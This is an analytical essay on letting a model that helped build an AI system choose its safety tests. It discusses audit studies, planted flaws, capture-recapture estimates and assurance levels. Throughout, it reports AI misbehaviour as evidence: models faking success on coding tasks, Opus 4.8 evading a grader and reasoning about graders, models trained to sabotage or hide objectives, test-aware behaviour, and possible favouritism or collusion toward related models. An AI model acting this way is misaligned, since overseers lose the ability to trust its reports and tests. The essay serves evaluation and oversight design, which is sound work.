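Choosing the tests means deciding which hazards to look for and which situations might bring them out. The case against giving this job to an AI that helped build the system has five premises:

1. The choice of tests fixes which failures anyone can find, and a test that nobody chose leaves no trace.
2. A builder's blind spots match the faults in what it built.
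3. What researchers have learned from tests of ordinary programs also holds for safety tests.
4. A later review doesn't restore the missing tests.
5. The builder may favour a pass.

The argument holds without the last premise, because an honest builder can still have blind spots. Including that premise makes the argument stronger but harder to support.

### A missing test leaves no trace

Suppose there are 1,000 possible scenarios for testing a coding agent, and ten of them would reveal that it deletes files when two people share a folder. A tester has time to run 100. If the tester picks them at random, the chance of missing all ten is

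(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

because all ten would have to be among the 900 scenarios that the tester leaves out.

A builder that has never thought about shared folders will choose none of the ten, so it will miss the failure however many times it repeats the exercise. Even if it ran all the other 990 scenarios, its results would look just like those for an agent that never deletes files. By contrast, a random tester who draws a fresh 100 for the next release has only a 12% chance of missing the failure both times.

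The builder can also do better than random choice in the same example. Suppose it suspects that shared folders are a weak point, and each of the ten scenarios has a 50% chance of being among the 100 it chooses. It will then miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times. A builder that was blind to 10% of the kinds of failure and this well informed about the rest would do much better than random choice. Random choice would do better only if the builder was blind to more than about 35% of the kinds of failure. Nobody can work out that percentage from the builder's own test results.

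In real audits, the choice of tester changes the results a lot. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit two models, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as the investigators. Three judge models from other companies scored how badly the target behaved on a scale from 1 to 10. Each figure below is the average of 20 sessions.

| Behaviour | Target | GPT-5.6 Sol investigating | Grok 4.5 investigating |
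|---|---|---|---|
| Faking success on a coding task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Faking success on a coding task | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Endorsing a faulty code change under pressure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Endorsing a faulty code change under pressure | Grok 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A developer who used only GPT-5.6 Sol as the investigator might conclude that neither model fakes success. Both investigators had the same instructions, so their findings differed because of the situations they invented and how they pursued them.

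One objection is that failures can be found without a test designed to catch them. For example, by monitoring its internal traffic, Anthropic learned that Claude Opus 4.8 tried to get around a block on certain websites in less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Monitoring is a good second chance to catch mild failures, but the first sign of the worst ones could be the disaster that the test was supposed to prevent.

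### Whether blind spots match the faults

Models tend to repeat their misreadings in the tests they write, judge their own recent actions leniently, and make the same mistakes as related models. But the table above shows how far a particular case can depart from these tendencies. Grok found more faked success in itself than GPT-5.6 Sol found in Grok. It found less endorsement of faulty code in itself than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but more in DeepSeek, which is closer to what the premise predicts. Only one model audited itself, and each figure comes from just 20 sessions, so neither result is strong evidence.

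A related tester can also overturn the builder's conclusions. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes fresh sessions of Claude Fable 5 that checked the work of a lead analyst from the same model family. After reading only part of the record, the analyst had claimed that the control condition of a trial run was clean. A fresh session scanned the full record and found that the claim was false, and the project had to repair its detector before the main experiment. But the paper also warns that the analyst and the fresh sessions might overlook the same kinds of violation, so a model from another family repeated two of the main analyses.

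The premise is true often enough to matter, but it doesn't justify ignoring a related tester's findings. A fault that such a tester finds is as real as any other, so the premise is a reason to doubt its results only when it finds no faults.

### From code tests to safety tests

Most of the evidence about builders as testers comes from ordinary programs. In the experiments with faulty code, models that could see the code often chose an input that made the program go wrong, then expected the wrong answer. This is a good reason not to let the builder decide what counts as a pass, but a weaker reason not to let it choose scenarios. Some evidence also concerns the choice of scenarios. Sion and April's builder left some of its own correct work untested, and the agents that Hamdi and colleagues studied often tried too few kinds of situations.

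In safety testing, choosing a test is harder to separate from deciding what counts as a pass. Someone who proposes testing a £50 order can leave the right answer to the specification, but someone who proposes a scenario about flattery has to describe what flattery would look like, and that description guides the judge. A builder's misunderstanding can therefore affect the scoring through the choice of scenario.

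Even capable judges disagree when there is no correct answer to check against. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares how Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same audits of Opus 4.8. One scale measured whether Opus 4.8 followed the user at the expense of its standing instructions, for example by skipping an approval step. Opus 5 never gave a score above 4 out of 10 on this scale. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 5 or more in 17 sessions, and in most of these Opus 5 had rated Opus 4.8's conduct as admirable. Opus 5 may be lenient towards a fellow Claude model, or the two judges may disagree about when a rule matters.

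#### Targets that recognise a test

Unlike an ordinary program, a model can notice that it is being tested, and it may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) divides the clues that reveal a test into two kinds. Some come from the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others come from a clumsy simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or an obviously planted temptation.

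Clues from the task that tell a model it is being tested may do less harm than they seem to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the same task would make a model equally suspicious in real use, the test still represents real use reasonably well. This argument doesn't apply to clues from the simulation, because they wouldn't be present in real use.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which voicing suspicion had little effect on what open models did, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation.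 In one episode, a model decided that it was in a test where the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

Anthropic tried suppressing Opus 4.8's internal signals that it recognised a test, and the model's behaviour changed only modestly. Anthropic reports similarly modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test.

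If a model can recognise text written by related models, letting the builder write the scenarios would make this problem worse. Nobody seems to have measured, in a controlled way, whether scenarios written by a related model are easier to recognise as tests. The nearest evidence comes from Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator for target models from three companies. They showed each target an audit and a record of real use and asked which was more realistic. A target that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

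| Target | Chose an ordinary audit | Chose an audit revised with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The middle column shows no clear family pattern, since GPT-5.5 saw through Claude's scenarios as easily as Opus 4.8 did. The realism scores that Slater and colleagues collected from outside judges don't show one either. When Grok audited itself, its scenarios about faking success scored slightly lower than the ones it wrote for DeepSeek, but its scenarios about faulty code scored slightly higher. Neither study was designed to isolate the effect of family. The targets in both also differ in ability, and *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* questions how robust this kind of comparison is.

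Changing who writes the tests might not help much anyway. *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that full audits were no harder to recognise when the investigator had a tool that wrote more realistic prompts. The harmful scenarios and the odd structure of the conversations still revealed that they were tests. Models also recognise outsiders' tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named two outside evaluators, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning while Apollo was testing it.

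#### Tuning a model until it passes

When an ordinary program fails a test, the developer fixes it and runs the test again. AI developers do this too, but training can correct a model's behaviour in the tested situations without changing it in others.

Choosing among versions has a similar effect even if no version is trained on the tests. Suppose every version of a model has the same hidden fault, and each has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. A developer who tests up to ten versions and releases the first to pass has a 65% chance of releasing a faulty model.

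Anthropic took precautions against this with Opus 4.8. Apart from a review of the model's behaviour in training, none of its alignment tests used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as the training. The company's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", where improving a score stops improving the thing it measures. Anthropic treats this as a risk of the training process.

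Keeping training material separate from tests is harder when the builder chooses the tests. If a model writes training tasks for its successor and later writes the successor's tests, it may well think of the same situations for both, even if nobody copies a file. Even very loose overlap might be enough to affect the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed got safer scores without ever mentioning a test.

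Changing a model after a bad result isn't always gaming the test. Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had made the model more dishonest, so it dropped that training for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 behaved better in a simulated vending business run by the company Andon Labs, but it earned less, partly because scammers fooled it more easily. Removing a cause of dishonesty is more likely to help in untested situations than training the model to pass a particular scenario.

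So the numbers from code tests don't transfer to safety tests, but the point about omissions still applies, because no test can reveal a failure in a situation that nobody tried. Safety testers also face two problems that code testers don't, recognition and tuning, and both would remain even if a complete outsider chose every scenario.

### Whether a review can restore what is missing

A reviewer usually starts with a list of tests and checks whether each one is good. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used this method for a large set of model-written scenarios, with people reviewing each one for realism, difficulty and fit with the behaviour under study. In a separate exercise, participants rated 100 scenarios for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. Checks like these can remove bad scenarios, but a reviewer could approve every scenario without noticing that none of them involved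 shared folders.

Reviewers can notice gaps if someone asks them to look. Claude Mythos Preview did so when it pointed out that the Opus 4.8 assessment had no test for training-gaming, although its access to staff discussions gave it an advantage over most reviewers.

Timing also matters. That review came when the draft was nearly final, and Anthropic published its findings without the missing test. The fresh Claude sessions overturned the analyst's claim about the control condition before the main experiment, while there was still time to change the experiment. The premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it fairly describes a review that comes after the tests have finished.

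### A builder that favours a pass

During internal use at Anthropic, Opus 4.8 evaded an automated grader, aiming for a pass instead of a good result. It may have been right that the grader had misjudged its work, but a builder that trusts its own judgement over an existing check is a poor choice to design the next one.

Anthropic also found early versions of Opus 4.8 reasoning about graders that nobody had mentioned. One version, while scheduling a social-media post, listed what a grader would "probably" check. Anthropic took such cases to mean that the model, at that stage, put looking successful ahead of being successful. It saw no clear examples of the finished model reasoning openly about graders in this way.

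These cases involve models trying to finish their own tasks, and there is little evidence that models also want their successors to pass safety tests. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* raises the possibility that a model acting as investigator could favour models from its own family by asking them easy questions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the company used both that model and Opus 4.6 as investigators and judges and found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. Both are Claude models, so this result doesn't rule out a shared preference for their own family.

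Models could also collude in principle. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they acknowledge that giving the target influence over its own audit creates an opportunity for it.

The evidence for this premise is too weak to support an accusation against any current model, but it does justify a precaution, because a builder that wanted the system to pass would do more damage than one that didn't know what to test. It could leave out the ten shared-folder scenarios, as a builder unaware of them would, and also argue against them when somebody else suggested them.

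### The case for the builder

The main argument for involving the builder is that it knows where the system is weak. It knows which parts were hard to write, which fixes were hurried and which assumptions nobody checked. An outsider may spend most of its time on parts that work well.

Some kinds of inside knowledge help less than expected. Slater and colleagues gave investigators records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. Scores for faking success rose with every pair of models, from 1.7 to 6.1 in one case, but giving the investigators only the benchmark's abstract, which describes ways of cheating, produced most of the same increase. The benefit of the records also disappeared when the researchers worded the scenario differently, and the records had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours. Slater and colleagues still expect better-presented records to help a capable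 investigator.

The experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues is more encouraging. A copy of the target criticised each step of the audit and advised the investigator on how to make it look more like real use. The revised audits were harder for every target to recognise (see the last column of the table), and they exposed different failures. Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a harmful request made to look legitimate in 19 of nearly 150 sessions, up from 4. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken. However, longer audits that used a similar amount of computation without the target's advice exposed even more bad behaviour, although the targets recognised them more easily.

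When GPT-5.5 was the target, the advice also made the audits drift from their purpose. In one scenario, the model ran environmental monitoring at a power station. In the original version, it discovered falsified emission figures and overrode an order to stand down. After the advised changes, no emission limit was exceeded, nobody gave such an order, and the plant manager was available, so the decision the test was about never arose. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific goal of a test in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 was the adviser instead in ten of the scenarios, the audits stayed closer to their purpose. The drift could happen without GPT-5.5 trying to pass, because it was following the researchers' request to make the test more realistic.

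Developers also have material that outsiders lack, and it can make tests more realistic. When Anthropic compared audits for cheating at coding with real use, the audit seemed more realistic in 4.6% of comparisons. That share rose to 32.8% when the investigator had real standing instructions, tools and code. But an outside tester could use this material just as well, so this is a reason to give outside testers access to it rather than to let the builder choose the tests.

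The second argument comes from engineering, where designers normally take part in hazard analysis because they know how each part should work and what happens when it doesn't. Safety standards don't exclude them. ISO 26262, for example, requires a strictly independent reviewer for the hazard analysis, which implies that somebody closer to the design may have written it. This is a good precedent for consulting the builder, but it includes an independent reviewer who can reject the analysis.

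The third argument is that people can't write tests fast enough. They wrote most of the scenario list for the Opus 4.8 audit, but Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts for the whole assessment. People had to inspect and revise the existing scenarios for *Petri 2.0* by hand, and it added only 70 new ones. Anthropic says the most time-consuming part of the work is thinking up possible behaviours and situations.

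One compromise is for people to name the hazards and a model to write the test situations. To test how well Opus 4.8 followed its constitution, Anthropic identified 40 parts of the document, and an investigator model invented situations for each, about 1,000 in all. A team would struggle to write that many for every release. But any capable model could do this job, so the need for speed is a reason to use an AI, though not necessarily the one that helped build the system.

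### Proposing, vetoing and deciding

Letting the builder "choose the tests" can mean letting it propose tests for somebody else to consider, veto tests that others have proposed, or have the final say over the whole set. Separating these three powers resolves most of the disagreement.

| Argument | Proposing | Vetoing | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing test leaves no trace | No objection if others add tests | Against | Against |
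| The builder's blind spots match the faults | No objection if others add tests | Against | Against |
| The builder may favour a pass | Weak objection | Strongly against | Strongly against |
| The builder knows the weak points | For | For a right to object | Not enough |
| Designers take part in hazard analysis | For | For a right to object | Not enough |
| People can't write tests fast enough | For using some AI | No bearing | Only over details |

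A builder can propose tests that nobody else would have thought of. Its proposals don't rule out other tests, but they can take up time that would be better spent on them. Suppose the tester has time for 100 scenarios and uses 80 of the builder's suggestions, none of which involve shared folders. If the tester picks the other 20 at random from the remaining scenarios, they will miss the shared-folder failure about 80% of the time. The GPT-5.5 audits also show that advice can do damage when the investigator accepts it without checking it against the purpose of the test. The tester therefore needs to limit the share of scenarios that come from the builder, and somebody needs to keep in mind what each test is for.

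A veto is more dangerous because it can remove a test that somebody did think of. The builder may sincerely consider the shared-folder scenarios pointless because it never imagined the problem. But builders are sometimes right that a test is broken, as one was in Sion and April's experiment. A builder with only a right to object can still point out broken tests, while somebody else decides whether to drop them. If that person also records the reason, there is a record of the objection, which there wouldn't be for a scenario that nobody proposed.

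None of the arguments for the builder justifies giving it the final say over which hazards to test. The builder can point out weak points, take part in hazard analysis and write tests quickly while another person or organisation makes that decision.

The exception is the fine detail, because an investigator model may take dozens of turns in a session and no person can approve each one across thousands of sessions. An AI has to decide what the simulated user says next. If that AI is related to the target, people can still choose the hazard, set the scenario's purpose in writing, and read a sample of the sessions to check whether the test created the intended situation.

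## How to measure an AI tester's independence and decide how much is needed

Whoever has the final say over the tests still has to choose an AI to run them. An AI's model family and what it has read give some idea of how it will perform. But independence matters because it helps a tester find faults, and people can directly measure how well an AI finds them.

Suppose experimenters know of 100 faults in a program. The builder's own tests detect 40 of them, and another tester detects 30. If the testers' successes were unrelated, the other tester would detect 30% of the faults the builder found (12 of 40) and 30% of those the builder missed (18 of 60). If it instead detects 24 of the 40 and only 6 of the 60, it mostly repeats the builder's work. A tester that detected only 20 faults, including 12 that the builder missed, would add twice as many new faults to the builder's results.

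### Planting known faults

This comparison requires faults that somebody already knows about. The usual way to get them is to plant them:

1. Someone outside the test team prepares programs with known faults, mixes in correct programs and keeps the list secret.
2. Testers from the builder's family and from other families receive the same files, instructions and computing budget.
3. The experimenters count the faults each tester detects, the correct programs it wrongly flags, and the builder's misses that it catches.
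4. They repeat the exercise with builders from other families, to tell a family blind spot from a general lack of skill.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues) traces fault seeding to Mills, who used it in 1972 to estimate how many real faults a program had. If a tester finds 40 of 50 planted faults and also 12 real ones, the 12 are presumably about 80% of the real faults, so there are about 15. Later engineers objected that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If the 12 are only 40% of the real faults, there are 30.

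Experimenters can avoid this problem by using mistakes a builder really made. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python programs and kept 110 that passed the tests Haiku could see but failed hidden ones. An OpenAI model and a stronger Anthropic model then each read these programs eight times, along with 150 correct ones, and graded any problem as serious or minor.

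| What counts as a flag | Programs | OpenAI auditor | Anthropic auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only serious problems | Faulty | 30.0% | 3.6% |
| Only serious problems | Correct | 16.0% | 3.3% |
| Any problem | Faulty | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| Any problem | Correct | 19.3% | 34.0% |

The related auditor looks almost useless when only serious problems count, but when minor ones count too, it flags far more of the faulty programs than the outsider does and raises more false alarms. The two auditors evidently differed in what they considered serious, and a developer who saw only the first two rows could easily mistake that difference for a family blind spot. The auditors also ran with different sampling settings, and Dong used only one builder, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of family.

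The answer key needs checking too. Every auditor from the first three families that Dong tried failed to flag the same 57 faulty programs. Two model raters later judged that, for 44 of these, the specification did not settle the behaviour that the hidden tests required. In two related studies, Dong found that some flags on supposedly clean items identified real defects in how the items had been made.

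A small experiment can also miss a real bias. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) found no sign that models were more lenient toward their own records, but it could have detected only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more.

### Models with hidden flaws

For audits of a model's aims and behaviour, researchers train a flaw into the model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate. VentureBeat reported that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

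Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI investigators can repeat it as often as the experimenters like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes two wider problems with audits: they take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to know whether an audit caught everything.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of Haiku's ten final guesses named the behaviour.

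With ordinary conversation alone, the AI tester succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which another model generated varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped less. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw, averaging 51.3% across the tools on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A tester's score on one kind of planted flaw is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

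An earlier tester's report can narrow a search as much as a builder's notes can. In one experiment, some investigators could read summaries of audits that Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, had already run on the same model. Their overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, they identified a model that deferred to users, but they identified a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. They questioned the target about a third as often as investigators without the summaries, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

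Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated investigator produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit setting from about 700 scenarios, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge them.

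The researcher got all five right. The automated report and average scores alone exposed only one saboteur. Summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging thousands of them hid the evidence. The AI therefore scored the transcripts well but interpreted the results badly, and the researcher did better by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. However, this was an easy test because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

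None of these games compared related and unrelated investigators. The closest evidence is the experiment on small models, in which an auditing tool with the target's quirk did much worse than one without it. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could rerun the game with investigators from several companies. For a proper comparison, they would also need to plant the same flaws in targets from each of those companies.

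### Estimating what two testers missed

In a real release, nobody knows the total number of faults. Biologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch 40, mark them and put them back. If 24 of the next 30 fish they catch have marks, about 80% of all the fish are marked, so the lake holds about 50.

Software engineers use the same calculation with two testers. If one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30 and they have 24 in common, then

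estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different faults, so about four remain.

The estimate depends on the testers finding faults independently. Suppose the program has 100 faults, and neither tester can recognise half of them. Of the other 50, one tester finds 80% and the other 60%, so they find 40 and 30, with 24 in common. These are the same figures as before, but 54 faults remain undiscovered. The estimate included only the faults that these testers could recognise. Agreement between similar testers can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

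Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the estimate on inspections of requirements documents by NASA professionals, where the researchers knew the number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best methods had a typical error of 5 to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates run low, because real inspections don't meet the method's assumptions.

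Two testers can still be enough for a modest purpose. El Emam and Laitenberger found that a suitable estimate from two inspectors led to better decisions about whether to repeat an inspection than a policy of never repeating one.

Dong's study of faulty data shows how well the method can work when the testers are very different. A conventional program that checked data against its documentation found 92 of 140 planted faults, and the OpenAI auditor found 65. Together they found 112, so both found 45. This gives an estimate of 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133 faults in total, which is 5% too low. The auditor caught 42% of the faults the program missed, close to the 49% it caught among those the program found, so ordinary software may be the most independent partner for an AI tester for some faults.

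With only two testers and no planted faults, a developer can't tell from the overlap in their findings whether the testers are independent. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count disease cases from two registers that depend on the same doctors. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that they need a third source to check for this dependence. An AI developer could add a third tester, or first measure the overlap on planted faults.

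#### The chance of meeting a new failure

It may also be more useful to estimate the chance that a user meets an undiscovered fault than the number of faults remaining, because ten faults in an obscure menu can affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates this chance by dividing the number of faults that have turned up exactly once by the number of reports. If 2,000 ordinary sessions with an AI agent produce six kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

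This figure is too high on average, which is the safer direction, but it can still be too low. In one of their simulations with 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true chance only 53% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a stricter limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A developer can check the limit after every testing session and stop when it is low enough, without weakening the guarantee.

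Both methods still need an independent judge. Failures of a type the judge doesn't recognise are never counted. Li and colleagues allow for an unreliable AI judge by combining its labels with some correct ones, but somebody has to supply those correct labels.

### Swapping the judge or the investigator

A developer can also replace one AI in the test and see whether the results change. Replacing the judge takes less work than planting faults, because the developer can use records it already has. It gives the same records and instructions to a judge from another model family, in a fresh conversation, and counts the verdicts that change in each direction. People then read the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. To replace the investigator, the developer has to run new sessions, and it should run several because results vary between them.

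The records should come from more than one target, as an experiment in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) illustrates. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked 300 solutions to science problems for illegitimate shortcuts. GPT-5.2 was strict even with its own solutions, flagging 35.3% of them, while the other two judges flagged only 21.6%. It flagged more of the other solutions (41.9%), but this may be because its own deserved fewer flags, rather than because of mild favouritism.

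Having a judge from each family check both families' records helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a judge from family A flags 20% of A's records and 30% of B's. If a judge from family B flags 30% of A's and 40% of B's, both judges rate A as better behaved by ten points, and A's judge is more lenient to both families. If B's judge instead flags 40% of both, at least one judge probably favours its own family. A judge from a third family could help to show which one.

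The replacement also has to make different mistakes in practice. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured error consistency between models that judged factual claims. Error consistency is the older measure that Goel and colleagues developed into CAPA, and 0 again means no more overlap than chance. Two large judges from different families, Qwen and Gemma, scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. Both large judges got the same 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Replacing Qwen with Gemma would have changed little and given false reassurance.

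Adding a second model as a checker can make results worse. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports experiments in which one model audited another's judgements for biases such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Adding GPT-4o as the auditor for sycophancy lowered the score slightly, from 0.655 to 0.640. Kimi K2.5 was the best of the models at resisting two other biases when judging alone, but the weakest at auditing for them. Developers therefore need to test the pair of models they plan to use.

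In other cases, switching to a different model finds something useful. *Gym-Anything* (2026) compared audits of some AI-built computer tasks by the builder's model and a different model. Both found the main fault in one application, but the different model found three more problems, including a file missing from the location given in the instructions. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* used a model from another family to recheck 3,636 figures in its records, and 99.59% matched, which is good evidence against reading errors specific to one model family in this part of the analysis.

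People who settle disagreements between judges can also have blind spots. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a reference program that silently dropped two samples from an analysis. Five AI models flagged this, but the expert reviewers didn't, probably because the program's author knew of a good reason for it.

### What each safeguard costs

Each safeguard deals with a different problem, so money can't buy independence in general. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give rough prices for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but call these estimates very uncertain. The other costs below come from the experiments and audits already described.

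| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Processing the record again | Khullar and colleagues: ratings ordered about 1 pair of patches in 100 wrongly, instead of 8 to 11 |
| Tests from the specification only | A good specification; about 67,000 tokens a run for a small service; some false alarms | Konstantinou and colleagues: about 25% of faults detected, against 14% with faulty code in view |
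| Another model family | A second supplier, and possibly sharing confidential files with it | Mixed: some gain in voting experiments, none in Sion and April's comparison |
| People choose the hazards | Hours or weeks of expert time | No controlled measurement, but it prevents a builder's blind spot from deciding what gets tested |
| Outside body | About $300,000 to several million dollars | Duflo and colleagues: 80% less false reporting after a package of reforms to factory audits |

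Testing in a fresh conversation takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it. Writing tests from the specification alone is also worthwhile for ordinary software, especially if the tester then reads the code and adds more tests. A tester from another model family is worth using when a trial shows that it catches problems the builder misses.

For small risks, a simple calculation is enough. Suppose a second tester costs $2,000 per release and catches one extra fault every two releases, or $4,000 per fault. That is too much if the typical fault wastes an hour of an employee's time, but well worth it if the fault exposes customers' bank details. The calculation doesn't work for a disaster that has never happened, because nobody knows how likely it is or how much a test reduces the risk. Engineers instead set integrity levels according to how bad a failure could be, and some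 researchers want something similar for AI audits.

### Levels of AI assurance

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. Fortune (2026) described its aim as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

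| Level | Length and access | What it should detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; use of several model versions and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
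| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, with heavy investment.

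The levels are useful because an auditor who uses them has to state what a clean result doesn't rule out. A two-week study and a two-year investigation can both end with "we found no serious problem", and readers need to know which one produced the result. On this scale, METR's ten-day reviews of Anthropic's models would be AAL-1 at most, while its embedded team could approach AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, that its conclusions go out of date quickly, and that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise without good safety standards to audit against. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests. The two lower levels offer little protection against a company that cheats this way.

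The paper's lists of what each level detects are also open to criticism because they are expert expectations, without measured success rates. The hidden-objective game supports the idea that deeper access helps human teams, but AuditBench's AI investigator did best with tools that needed no access to the target's internal activity. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit if audits became standard.

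AAL-1, the recommended minimum, also requires little more than ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. It therefore does little about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, the problem for which the evidence for independence is strongest. Routine audits can become very unreliable under that arrangement, as they did in Gujarat's factories. Like the current laws, the levels don't limit how closely an auditor's AI may be related to the target, although AAL-4 calls for several teams with "no shared dependencies". Publishing the results of a judge swap and the detection rate on planted flaws would fill much of this gap.

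### Two worked cases

No standard or experiment settles how to combine these safeguards. The recommendations in both of these invented cases are the author's own judgements.

#### An agent that files meeting notes

A ten-person office asks a coding model to build an agent that sorts meeting notes into shared folders. The office keeps nightly backups, and the worst likely result is a lost morning.

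One employee should spend half an hour listing the hazards, such as deleting a note, overwriting a colleague's edits or filing a private note in an open folder. A fresh copy of the builder can then write tests from the written requirements, and add more after reading the program. The builder should list the parts it found difficult. If any result needs judgement, a model should judge it in a separate conversation.

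Before relying on this tester, the office could plant ten faults and see how many it catches. If it misses several, the office should try a model from another family and keep whichever catches more of the faults the builder missed. An outside audit would be excessive here. But if the notes included medical or disciplinary records, a leak could do lasting harm, and someone outside the project should choose which hazards to test for.

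#### A model that will help train its successor

An AI company wants its new model to work on training the next one for days without supervision. The model could edit the software that monitors it. A mistake or sabotage could go unnoticed and affect later models, so this case needs most of the safeguards.

An outside body should name the hazards, have the final say over the scenarios, control its own budget and publish without the company's approval. It should have at least AAL-2 access. The new model and related models may propose up to a fifth of the scenarios and object to any others in writing. The one-fifth limit is arbitrary, chosen to leave most of the testing time for other people's ideas.

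The outside body should use investigators and judges from at least two model families, and choose them by how well they detect planted flaws. People should read every session that any judge objects to, and some that every judge passed. They should look at the worst individual transcripts as well as the averages, since averaging hid two of Anthropic's three saboteurs.

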